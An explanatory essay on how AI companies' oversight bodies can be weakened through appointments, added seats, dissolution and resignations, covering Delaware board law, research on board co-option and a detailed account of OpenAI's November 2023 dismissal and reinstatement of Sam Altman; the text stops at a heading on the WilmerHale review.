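# How AI oversight bodies lose their power through membership changes, dissolution and resignations

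## Who creates, fills and abolishes an AI oversight body

An AI oversight body is a committee, board, council or trust set up to review or restrain a company's decisions about artificial intelligence, such as whether to release a new model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each had at least one. Some of these bodies can block a product's release, while others can only advise. The company, or people close to it, usually picked the first members, and often the same people can also pick later members or close the body down. A company with these powers can change the body's membership instead of overruling decisions it dislikes.

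### Advice, vetoes and ways around them

A company is free to reject the advice of an advisory body, however eminent its members and however many years the company has followed their advice. A body with a veto has the power to stop a decision that management wants to take. The difference matters when management disagrees with the body and goes ahead anyway, because management has broken a rule only if the body had a veto, whether that veto sits in a board resolution, a corporate charter or a contract.

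An oversight body's veto can be a halt right, which lets it stop a release that would otherwise go ahead, or an approval right, which means no release can go ahead until the body approves it. The difference matters a great deal once the body stops working. Suppose every member of a safety committee resigns on Monday and the company wants to launch a model on Friday. If the committee had a halt right, the launch goes ahead because nobody is left to stop it. If it had an approval right, the launch has to wait until someone appoints new members or changes the rules. A company can therefore escape a halt right just by leaving the seats empty, but to escape an approval right it has to find friendlier members or rewrite the committee's powers.

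Documents don't always separate the power to approve an action from the power to halt one. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which that office agreed not to object to OpenAI's corporate restructuring. One clause says the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit will have "an effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions. Another confirms that the committee can halt releases.

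An override is an open decision by a higher authority to set aside a body's ruling. Neutralization is a change to the body's members or existence that leaves it unable or unlikely to use its power, whether or not anyone intended that. If a five-member safety committee votes to hold back a model and the full board then votes to release it, the board has overridden the committee. The minutes record both votes, and the directors who voted for release have to answer for it. If the board instead replaces three of the five members and the new committee approves the model, nobody has been overruled, and the minutes record only a safety committee's approval. The public gets the same model either way, but after neutralization there may be no visible disagreement for a journalist, regulator or court to ask about.

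### Four kinds of body

The loosest arrangement is an outside advisory council, a group of experts whom a company invites to comment on its work. Google announced one in March 2019. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that the council would review the company's projects and plans, but a right to review them does not include the power to block them. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named the eight members, gave them a term running through 2019 with four meetings, and described their task as providing "diverse perspectives to inform our work". Nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council with a note at the top of the same web page. A company can end any such council this way unless it has signed a contract that limits its power to do so.

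A board committee is a group of a company's directors to whom the full board assigns a particular subject. Directors oversee management and hire and fire the chief executive. OpenAI (2024) announced such a committee in May 2024. The board chose its members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave it an advisory role at that point, asking it for recommendations. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October 2026, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. The board can remove a member from a committee but leave that person as an ordinary director, or whoever has the power to remove directors can end both roles at once.

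A nonprofit board that controls a company oversees it from above. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, the business that builds and sells the models. The Foundation appoints all of the business's directors and, according to OpenAI, "can replace directors at any time". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from an advocacy group that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, points out that two-thirds of the shareholders can also dismiss directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

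A nonprofit has no stockholders to elect its board, so the sitting directors usually choose new members, which makes the board self-perpetuating. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced a new director, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who would also join its safety committee. The main outside check is the state. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

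The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, and under the California memorandum only the nonprofit's board can decide to give those shares up. Management therefore can't abolish this overseer, but it can hope for a nonprofit board that shares its views, so it matters who sits on that board. Not For Private Gain wrote in November 2025 that the nonprofit's and the company's boards consisted of the same people with one exception. This overlap weakens the nonprofit board's power to dismiss the company's directors, because most of its members would be dismissing themselves.

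Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of stock, is an example of a trust that elects directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned sale of shares to the public, gives the trust general, binding authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Trustees who dislike a model release therefore can't veto it and must work through the directors they elect.

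Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as the company's outside lawyers, compare this to how hospital boards renew themselves (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). They add that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before choosing successors, and that terms last only one year so that trustees regularly re-evaluate one another. Anthropic said when it introduced the trust that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's later S-1 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

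| Kind of body | Who appoints members | Who removes them | Who fills vacancies | Who can abolish the body or end its power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside advisory council | The company | The company | The company, if it wants to | The company, unless a contract prevents it |
| Committee of a company's board | The full board | The full board, from the committee; the electing stockholders, from the board itself | The full board | The full board, unless the charter, the bylaws or a contract prevents it |
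| Nonprofit board that controls a company | Usually the sitting directors | Whoever the charter and bylaws name, often the sitting directors | Usually the sitting directors | The nonprofit board, by giving up control; an attorney general may contest it |
| Trust that elects directors (Anthropic's terms) | The company's board at first, then the trustees | The trustees, by not renewing a one-year term | The trustees, after consulting the company | Trustees and stockholders together, or a large supermajority of stockholders alone |

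For a council or a committee, one group of people holds nearly all the powers listed in the table, and the body lasts as long as that group wants it to. A nonprofit board or a trust is more independent because the company no longer directly controls appointments once the body is set up. But somebody can end any of these arrangements, and it's worth finding out who before relying on the body.

### Why a committee's veto depends on the board

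OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. *§ 141. Board of directors* of the Delaware General Corporation Law sets the basic rules on boards and committees. The board manages the corporation, or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) provides otherwise. Subsection (c)(2), which covers corporations formed since July 1996, lets the board "designate 1 or more committees", each made up of one or more directors. A committee can use the board's powers only as far as the board's resolution or the company's bylaws allow.

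A board can delegate almost all of its authority to a committee, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching text. But the committee can't approve matters that the statute reserves for a stockholder vote, and it can't adopt, amend or repeal a bylaw. A safety committee therefore can't protect its future by writing itself into the company's bylaws.

Subsection (c)(2) does not mention dissolving a committee or removing its members, but the power is implied. The committee's authority comes from a resolution or a bylaw, and a board that passed a resolution can ordinarily pass another to amend or repeal it. The California Corporations Code is more explicit, providing that committees "serve at the pleasure of the board". A Delaware company can put the same phrase in its bylaws, and Law Insider's *Committees of the Board of Directors Clause Samples* includes a clause with that wording.

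Suppose a board resolves that no model may ship without its safety committee's consent, and the committee refuses consent for the next model. The chief executive can't lawfully ignore the refusal while the resolution stands. But the board can narrow the resolution to exclude that model, change the committee's members, or dissolve the committee. Under the default rules, five directors make a quorum on a board of nine and a majority of those present carries the vote, so as few as three directors could make any of these changes.

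A veto of this kind therefore protects against management, and only for as long as the board wants it to. It is still useful, because boards and chief executives do disagree, and a committee with a firm legal veto can slow a launch while the rest of the board decides. It offers much less protection when most of the board agrees with the chief executive, which is probably when an outsider would most want it to hold.

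The people who design a veto can make it harder to undo by writing it into the charter. Section 141(a) allows a charter to move powers away from the board, and stockholders normally have to vote on a charter amendment. The designers can also write a bylaw that requires more than a simple majority for changes, or give another party a contractual right to object. A clause in the California memorandum requires OpenAI's nonprofit to notify the attorney general before any material change to its safety committee's authority, but it does not require the attorney general's permission.

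Directors are harder to remove than committee members. Under section 141(k), stockholders holding a majority of the shares can normally remove a director with or without cause. But a charter may give one class of stock the right to elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. Anthropic's trust relies on this kind of provision, so the other stockholders can't remove the trust's directors merely because of how those directors vote. The same section applies to nonprofits, with "members" in place of "stockholders", unless the charter provides otherwise.

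### Four questions to ask of each case

Companies often change their committees and boards, mostly for routine reasons. Four questions help to distinguish an ordinary change from one that removed a safeguard for the public.

1. Did the body have binding power? When a company closes an advisory council it loses a source of criticism, which may be a real loss, but no veto disappears. The answer has to come from the resolution, charter or contract, since press releases tend to make bodies sound stronger than they are.
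2. Was the body in conflict with management before the change? A committee that had just refused a release is in a different position from one that had never refused anything. Conflict doesn't prove a motive, though without one a hostile reading needs some other support.
3. Who made the change? The person who wanted it and the person with the legal power to make it may not be the same. When members resign, they make the change themselves, even if the company's conduct drove them to it.
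4. What happened afterwards to the decision in dispute? The company may have released the product the next week, or dropped it anyway. If it dropped the product, the body may have got its way in the act of disappearing.

The effect of a change to an oversight body and the intent behind it need separate judgments, because who creates, fills and abolishes the body bears on each differently. The effect is the difference between what the body could do before and after the change, which can often be established from membership lists and governing documents. Evidence of what people were trying to achieve comes from emails, testimony and timing, most of which stays private unless somebody sues.

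A chief executive might fill a committee with allies who then vote no, and a body can lose power without anyone scheming against it. In May 2026 a director elected by Anthropic's trust resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. According to the post, in early October directors elected by the trust held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic planned this, and the trust itself had the power to fill the seat. While the seat was empty, though, the trust's directors could not outvote the rest of the board.

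## Appointing sympathetic members and adding seats

A company that expects to lose a vote on an oversight body can try to change who votes by replacing a critic, adding seats for its supporters, or choosing members at the outset who are unlikely to object. Replacements and new seats change an existing body, so anyone who knows how the members would have voted can work out the effect. Choosing sympathetic members at the start is harder to detect because there is no earlier body to compare with.

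### How many new members it takes

Suppose a body decides by majority vote, with every member voting. It has n members, b of whom would block a release. The company then adds k members who all favor the release, which brings the total to n + k.

Under a halt right, the blockers need a majority to stop the release, so b has to be more than half of n + k. They fall short once k is at least 2b − n, which is the number of blockers minus the original number of supporters. Under an approval right, the supporters need the majority. There are now n − b + k of them, so they outnumber the blockers only once k is greater than 2b − n. If the company adds exactly 2b − n members, the vote is tied and the motion fails, whether it is a motion to halt or to approve.

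If three of a body's five members want to stop a release, adding one sympathetic member makes the vote 3 to 3, so the motion to stop fails and the release goes ahead. If the release instead requires the body's approval, the same tie leaves the model unapproved, and the company needs a second new sympathetic member to win 4 to 3.

Replacing a member is more efficient than adding a seat, because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If three of five members would block a release and the company replaces one of them with a supporter, the 3–2 majority for blocking becomes a 3–2 majority for release, which is enough under either kind of right.

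| Members | Would block | New seats to defeat a halt right | New seats to defeat an approval right | Replacements to defeat a halt right | Replacements to defeat an approval right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

A body's size does not protect it by itself. A nine-member body with five members who would block the company is as easy to tip as a five-member body with three, because the blockers have a majority of one in both. A wider margin helps because a company that needs five or six new seats will have trouble passing them off as routine.

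Voting rules can shift these numbers by one. Where a motion needs a majority of the members present, as it does by default on a Delaware board, a newcomer who attends and abstains still counts toward the total. A motion to halt a release then fails if only three of the six members present vote for it, so the newcomer can defeat a halt right without voting for the release. Under an approval right, an abstention instead helps the members trying to block the release. If the chair favors the release and can break ties, a tie is enough to approve it.

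Replacing members and adding seats also require different legal powers. To replace a critic, the company has to remove someone or wait for a term to end. Adding seats doesn't require anyone to leave, so a rule against removing members won't prevent it unless another rule fixes the body's size. On a board committee, the board may not have to recruit anyone, because it can give the new seat to an existing director.

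### Choosing people who are unlikely to object

A company that chooses an oversight body's first members may never need to replace them. Suppose it picks five people from a large pool of qualified candidates, half of whom would object to a certain release. If the five decide independently, there is a 50% chance that at least three of them object. Suppose instead that the company favors candidates who are less worried about the risks, so that each has a 30% chance of objecting. The chance of a majority against the release drops to about 16%. At 20% each, it drops to about 6%.

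These figures are only illustrative, because real members influence one another. A mild preference in selection has a large effect because several members must object at once to block a decision. The effect doesn't require any of the five imaginary members to promise the company anything or vote dishonestly.

### What happens when chief executives help choose directors

AI oversight bodies are too few and too new for statistical study. Ordinary company boards are the nearest substitute, because chief executives have often helped choose the directors who oversee them.

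Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, compared the directors companies appointed with and without the chief executive's involvement. They counted a chief executive as involved if he or she sat on the nominating committee, which proposes new directors, or if the company had no such committee. Companies with involved chief executives appointed fewer independent outsiders and more outsiders with conflicts of interest. Their share prices also responded less favorably to new directors, even independent ones, which suggests that investors noticed. Shivdasani and Yermack also found that companies had recently begun removing chief executives from the selection process.

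Stock exchange rules proposed in 2002 then required nominating committees to consist entirely of independent directors. The share of companies whose chief executive was involved in selecting directors, by Shivdasani and Yermack's definition, fell from about 54% in 1998 to 1.9% in 2010, according to *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014). Chief executives could still suggest names and approve the list of candidates, so Coles and colleagues used a measure that doesn't depend on committee membership. This measure, called co-option, is the number of directors who joined after the current chief executive took office, divided by the size of the board. If six of ten directors joined after the chief executive took office, co-option is 0.6.

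Average co-option was 0.47 from 1996 to 2010 at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies, although 69% of directors counted as independent.

Boards are usually more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company's shares do poorly. Coles and colleagues found that this link was almost two-thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation above average, which on a ten-member board means about three more co-opted directors. On a fully co-opted board, the link nearly disappeared. The same increase in co-option was associated with about 7% more pay for the chief executive, or roughly $345,000 a year, and the extra pay wasn't compensation for tying pay more closely to results.

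The finding about independent directors matters most for AI oversight. Formally independent directors who joined after the chief executive were associated with weak monitoring, while those who were already on the board were associated with stronger monitoring. Co-option kept rising the longer the chief executive stayed in office, but the share of independent directors remained at around 69%, so checking that share alone would not have revealed the change.

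Co-option may not have caused the weaker monitoring, since companies with dominant chief executives might have both compliant boards and high pay for some other reason. To test this, Coles and colleagues used the 2002 exchange rules, which also required a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short added independent directors. The reform was meant to strengthen boards, but it also raised co-option because these directors joined after the chief executive. The effect on pay held up well in this test. The effect on dismissals had the same sign but was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

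Another reason for caution is that the researchers treated any departure before the age of 60 as forced, because companies seldom admit to firing a chief executive. They also found, puzzlingly, that at a given level of performance, chief executives with more co-opted boards were more likely to leave before 60. This may be because co-option builds up over a chief executive's tenure and departures come at the end of it, although the researchers controlled for tenure. The dismissal result therefore concerns how closely departures follow poor returns, and doesn't show that co-opted boards keep their chief executives longer.

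Co-option is also a crude way to classify an individual director. It counts every director who joined after the chief executive as captured, including those the chief executive opposed. A director who joined later can still vote to dismiss the chief executive, as one did at OpenAI in November 2023.

### Later studies

Ferri, Ou and Wang (2025), in *Searching for Directors*, looked more directly at who proposed each director. Since 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies to disclose who recommended a new independent director. The researchers examined 20,746 appointments from 2010 to 2019 and found the disclosure for only 27% of them. Among those, search firms recommended 42%, sitting independent directors 29%, and the chief executive or other executives 20%.

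Executives recommended directors more often where the chief executive was powerful, for instance because they also chaired the board. Shareholders later cast more votes against these directors, which Ferri and colleagues interpret as a reaction to a management-friendly stance. These directors had no better executive experience than those whom independent directors had found, and less experience on boards, so the data gave little support to the innocent explanation that chief executives know impressive people whom the board could not otherwise reach.

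The true share of executives' picks is probably above 20%, because companies have a reason not to disclose them. Even among the search firms' candidates, about a quarter already had a direct connection to someone on the board, and in 70% of those cases that person was the chief executive. Ferri and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the source of a recommendation causes a director's later behavior.

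A narrower finding, about clawback provisions, is closer to the problem of a safety veto. These provisions let a company recover pay from executives, typically after it has had to correct its accounts. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* reports that co-opted boards were less likely to adopt one. The gap was wider when a co-opted director sat on the pay committee, and wider again when the company was more likely to have to use the provision. If safety committees behave similarly, a co-opted one might accept restrictions that seem remote and resist those about to affect a product, but no one has tested that.

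In *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, Hasan and Miah (2025) reviewed 30 articles and concluded that most find co-option harmful to companies. That count deserves some skepticism, because the 30 include work on local elites in Sierra Leone and on religion and politics. About 70% of the articles concern US companies, and only 17 of the 30 try to separate cause from effect.

Findings conflict on how co-opted boards affect takeover defenses. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, linked these boards to more defenses against hostile takeovers. Their own review cited an earlier result that linked them to fewer, on the theory that a chief executive with a friendly board needs less protection from other sources. The evidence that co-option weakens the monitoring of chief executives is fairly good, but researchers agree much less about how it affects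 a company's other decisions.

### What independence tests check

A company accused of packing a body will often reply that the new members are independent. The word usually refers to a formal test, and the New York Stock Exchange's is among the best known. NYSE (2026) requires most directors of a listed company to be independent, and its tests deal mainly with employment, money and family. A director fails in any of these situations, among others:

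- The director worked for the company within the last three years, or a close relative was an executive officer there in that time.
- The director or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of the last three years, leaving aside directors' fees and some deferred pay.
- The director works for another business whose annual payments to or from the company exceeded $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three years.

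The board must also decide that the director has no "material relationship" with the company. This broader test can cover ties that the specific rules leave out, but the directors apply it to their own colleagues.

Even the rules on money have gaps that matter for AI. Under the NYSE rules, donations to a tax-exempt organization don't count as business payments. An AI company could give several million dollars to a nonprofit research institute and appoint the institute's head as a director without failing the payments test. The company would have to disclose donations above a threshold, and the board would have to consider whether they affected the director's independence. The rules also exclude directors' fees, so pay for serving on the board never counts, however generous it is.

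Friendship is harder to detect. James Craigie, a former chief executive of the consumer goods company Church & Dwight, later served as an independent director on its board. According to the SEC's *James R. Craigie* (2024), he concealed a close friendship with a company executive. The two couples took six holidays together, and Craigie spent more than $100,000 on the other couple's travel. The agency alleged that he also gave the executive confidential details of the search for the next chief executive. He settled without admitting or denying the charges, paid $175,000 and accepted a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

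Once the board learned of the friendship, it decided that Craigie was not independent. The broader test could therefore cover the relationship, but only after somebody disclosed it. Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025) quotes a letter in which the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, similarly complained that boards generally rely on questionnaires that directors fill in voluntarily. It is also unsettled how close a friendship must be to count. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Enforcement Action Against Church & Dwight Director* (2024) calls the question very fact-specific and finds little guidance in the settlement.

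The tests don't cover a shared outlook or gratitude for the seat. A director who believes that releasing models quickly is best for the world can pass every one of them, and it's hard to see how an exchange could write a rule against having opinions. *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings* (2023) suggests that directors feel a social obligation to return the favor to the chief executive who brought them in, but an exchange has no practical way to measure that obligation.

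Delaware law now gives these tests more weight. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), courts presume that a listed company's director is disinterested in a transaction if the director isn't a party to it and the board has found that the director meets the exchange's criteria. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption. Nomination by someone with a stake in the deal is not, by itself, evidence against the director. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) lists this rule among the features of the law that companies may not fully appreciate. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026 (Bell, Kristy and colleagues, *Open for Business*, 2026).

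The statute concerns lawsuits over conflicted transactions, such as a deal between a company and its controlling stockholder. It doesn't determine whether a safety committee is independent enough for its job. But a critic who wants to challenge such a deal will need more than the fact that the chief executive picked the directors who approved it.

Many AI oversight bodies fall outside the exchange rules, which apply to listed companies and don't bind a private company, a nonprofit board or an outside advisory council. Even a listed company is exempt from the requirements for a majority of independent directors and an independent nominating committee if one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors.

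### Good reasons to appoint a friendly member

Not every sympathetic appointment is suspect. Few people understand advanced AI systems well enough to judge a release, and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed in 2026, is a former OpenAI employee. Excluding everyone with such ties could leave a committee unable to question what management tells it. Research on audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts, offers some evidence that expertise helps. Cassell and colleagues (2018), as summarized by Hasan and Miah, found that companies with more co-opted audit committees were more likely to misstate their accounts, but that the effect was weaker when the committee's chair had accounting expertise.

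Trust between an oversight body and management can also be useful. The body depends on management for much of its information, and executives may bring bad news sooner to people they don't regard as enemies. Hasan and Miah cite work suggesting that co-option improves the advice directors give. *The bright side of co-opted boards* links co-option to more innovation, mainly through co-opted independent directors, on the reasoning that managers take more chances when they are less likely to lose their jobs over a failed project. This may benefit shareholders, but it is worrying in a body meant to stop dangerous releases, because the benefit comes from making managers less afraid of failure.

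Ordinary turnover also causes much co-option. Independent directors of large US companies had served for an average of 7.7 years in 2021, according to figures that Hasan and Miah quote. A chief executive who stays for ten years will outlast many of them without trying to remove anyone. Members, including critics, also leave because they are ill, busy or bad at the job.

The timing of an appointment and who proposed the candidate are better evidence of an attempt to weaken an oversight body than the new member's opinions. An appointment raises little suspicion if the previous member's term ended on schedule and the remaining members found the successor themselves, even if the successor turns out to agree with management. It is much more suspicious if a company adds a sixth seat the week after the body votes 3–2 to halt its model, and fills that seat with the chief executive's candidate.

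## Replacing the board after a conflict: OpenAI in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four gave up their seats. Only the board had the legal power to reverse the dismissal, and it did so after nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

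### What the board could do

When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described its nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and added that the independent directors held no equity. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain that OpenAI's lawyers designed the structure to put the nonprofit's charitable purposes first. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. GeekWire reported from court filings that a 2019 agreement gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. The examples do not include the choice of chief executive.

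The nonprofit's early bylaws, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), made the directors the corporation's only members. As members, they elected new directors, filled vacancies, voted on any dissolution, and could remove one another with or without cause. They could also act in writing, without a meeting or notice, if the number who signed would have been enough to pass the measure with every director present. The 2017 bylaws allowed seven directors and the board began 2023 with nine, so OpenAI had changed at least some of these terms by then. But *Non-profit motives*, an article published within days of the dismissal, also reported that a majority of directors could add or remove members.

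Any majority could therefore expel the minority, and under the 2017 terms it could do so without warning.

### How the majority shifted

Three of the nine directors left in 2023. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's Neuralink, left in March. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in the summer to run for president. The board had not filled their seats by November, when it consisted of three OpenAI co-founders (Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University).

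These departures made the dismissal possible. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* from October 2025, Sutskever said under oath that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one through what he called a sequence of rapid departures. The four directors who dismissed Altman were a majority of the six-member board, but on the earlier board of nine they would have needed a fifth vote from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. Sutskever recalled that the directors had left for different reasons, and nothing in his testimony suggests that anyone arranged the departures.

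Toner's seat was also in doubt. In October 2023 she published a paper that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticized OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and supported the idea at least at one point. Toner has since accused Altman of misleading other directors to push her out. Under cross-examination in 2026, Altman rejected the broader charge, saying he did not agree with former colleagues who had testified that he misled them, The Mendocino Voice reported.

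That dispute mattered because a replacement for Toner could have blocked Altman's dismissal. If Toner had left and nobody had replaced her, D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever could still have outvoted Altman and Brockman by 3 to 2. If a supporter of Altman had taken her seat, the vote would have been 3 to 3 and the motion to dismiss him would have failed. Sutskever had discussed Toner's removal with Altman weeks before he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

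### From the dismissal to the return

The case against Altman rested heavily on a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote at the independent directors' request. It opened with the charge that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

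On November 16 the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They told Altman at noon the next day and immediately published their announcement. In it they said that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of other researchers.

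Murati told Microsoft about the dismissal 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of it. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could hire him, ready to file on Monday morning. On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision. It replaced Murati, who by then was working to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that the company would hire Altman and key members of his team.

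The staff letter followed on Monday, November 20. More than 750 of the company's roughly 770 employees eventually signed it. They threatened to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, though he had helped carry out the dismissal three days earlier. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

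Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. He formally resumed his job on November 29. In a message OpenAI published that day, he wrote that the company had not lost a single employee.

### Why a board with full legal power gave way

The directors controlled the corporation that held OpenAI's name, contracts and software. But the people who knew how to build the models could quit, and the computing power, which Microsoft supplied, was also outside the directors' control. This usually does not threaten a board because a mass walkout is hard to organize. Employees who leave give up shares they have not yet fully earned, and nobody wants to be among the few who quit.

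Microsoft's job offer and the employees' letter removed two obstacles to leaving OpenAI. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, including enough to match the employees' pay and unvested equity. The letter showed each employee how many others were ready to go. Once most of the staff had signed, not signing was probably riskier than signing. Microsoft could not outvote the directors, but it could hire their employees to work under Altman with no nonprofit above them.

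Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. In principle, a nonprofit can prefer that its company close rather than become dangerous, which should make its board hard to threaten. But OpenAI's researchers would have built similar systems at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors had no say, so even a director who cared about the mission and not about OpenAI's survival had a reason to settle.

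Over that weekend, the directors discussed another option, a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, did not know which side had proposed it. He said the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

Nobody can be sure that the employees would have carried out their threat to leave. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and Nadella testified that hiring them all was "definitely not my preferred thing". But the directors would have had to test the threat with almost no allies, partly because they had given their largest investor only a few minutes' notice and their employees one sentence of explanation. Even Shear threatened to resign unless they produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article from the time.

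Murati could perhaps have kept Altman's dismissal from being reversed. Toner testified that Murati's information had been a significant factor in the decision, but that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team so. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner had a clear interest in spreading the blame, though the timing supports her account. Within weeks of supplying screenshots for Sutskever's memo, Murati signed a letter against the board members who had read it.

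Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Some witnesses at the later trial blamed bad legal advice to the board, but experts quoted in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

Overseers are usually the ones who resign en masse to put pressure on a company, as members of the ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, did in 2022. At OpenAI, employees put pressure on the board by threatening to resign. No rule about who appoints or removes directors could have prevented this, because the employees didn't need a vote to do it.

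### Choosing the new directors

The outgoing board did not surrender everything. Altman and Brockman lost their seats, D'Angelo kept his, and the new board was to commission an independent review. But Altman had a large part in deciding who would judge him. On November 21 he discussed candidates by text message with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith. An exhibit described by GeekWire shows how they sorted the names:

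- Scott gave Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". Nadella objected both to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and later testified that this was because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.
- Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation. She joined the board four months later.
- Altman proposed a board of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Smith thought Summers too mercurial to be given power over Altman's future. Altman was not happy either, writing "it’s bullshit but i want to save this", but he accepted him.

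Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was legally free to do so, but it was negotiating with Microsoft, which had just offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff. Altman couldn't rely on Summers but accepted him because the other side would agree to him, which counts against the idea that Altman simply picked his friends.

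Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo took over on November 29, with Taylor as chair and Microsoft as a non-voting observer. In March 2024 they added Desmond-Hellmann, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Fidji Simo, head of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the board at the same time.

| Date | Directors of the OpenAI nonprofit | Had voted to dismiss Altman |
|---|---|---|
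| November 16, 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 4 of 6 |
| November 17, 2023 | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 4 of 4 |
| November 29, 2023 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo | 1 of 3 |
| March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo, Altman | 1 of 7 |

Co-option also rose steeply. Only one of the six directors in early November 2023, Toner, had joined since Altman became chief executive in 2019. By March 2024, five of the seven directors had. Research on ordinary companies suggests that the second board would monitor less effectively than the first.

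The new directors also had a different kind of experience. In the March announcement, OpenAI emphasized their experience leading global organizations and dealing with regulators. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's candidates had a background in safety, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem and had wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

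### The WilmerHale review

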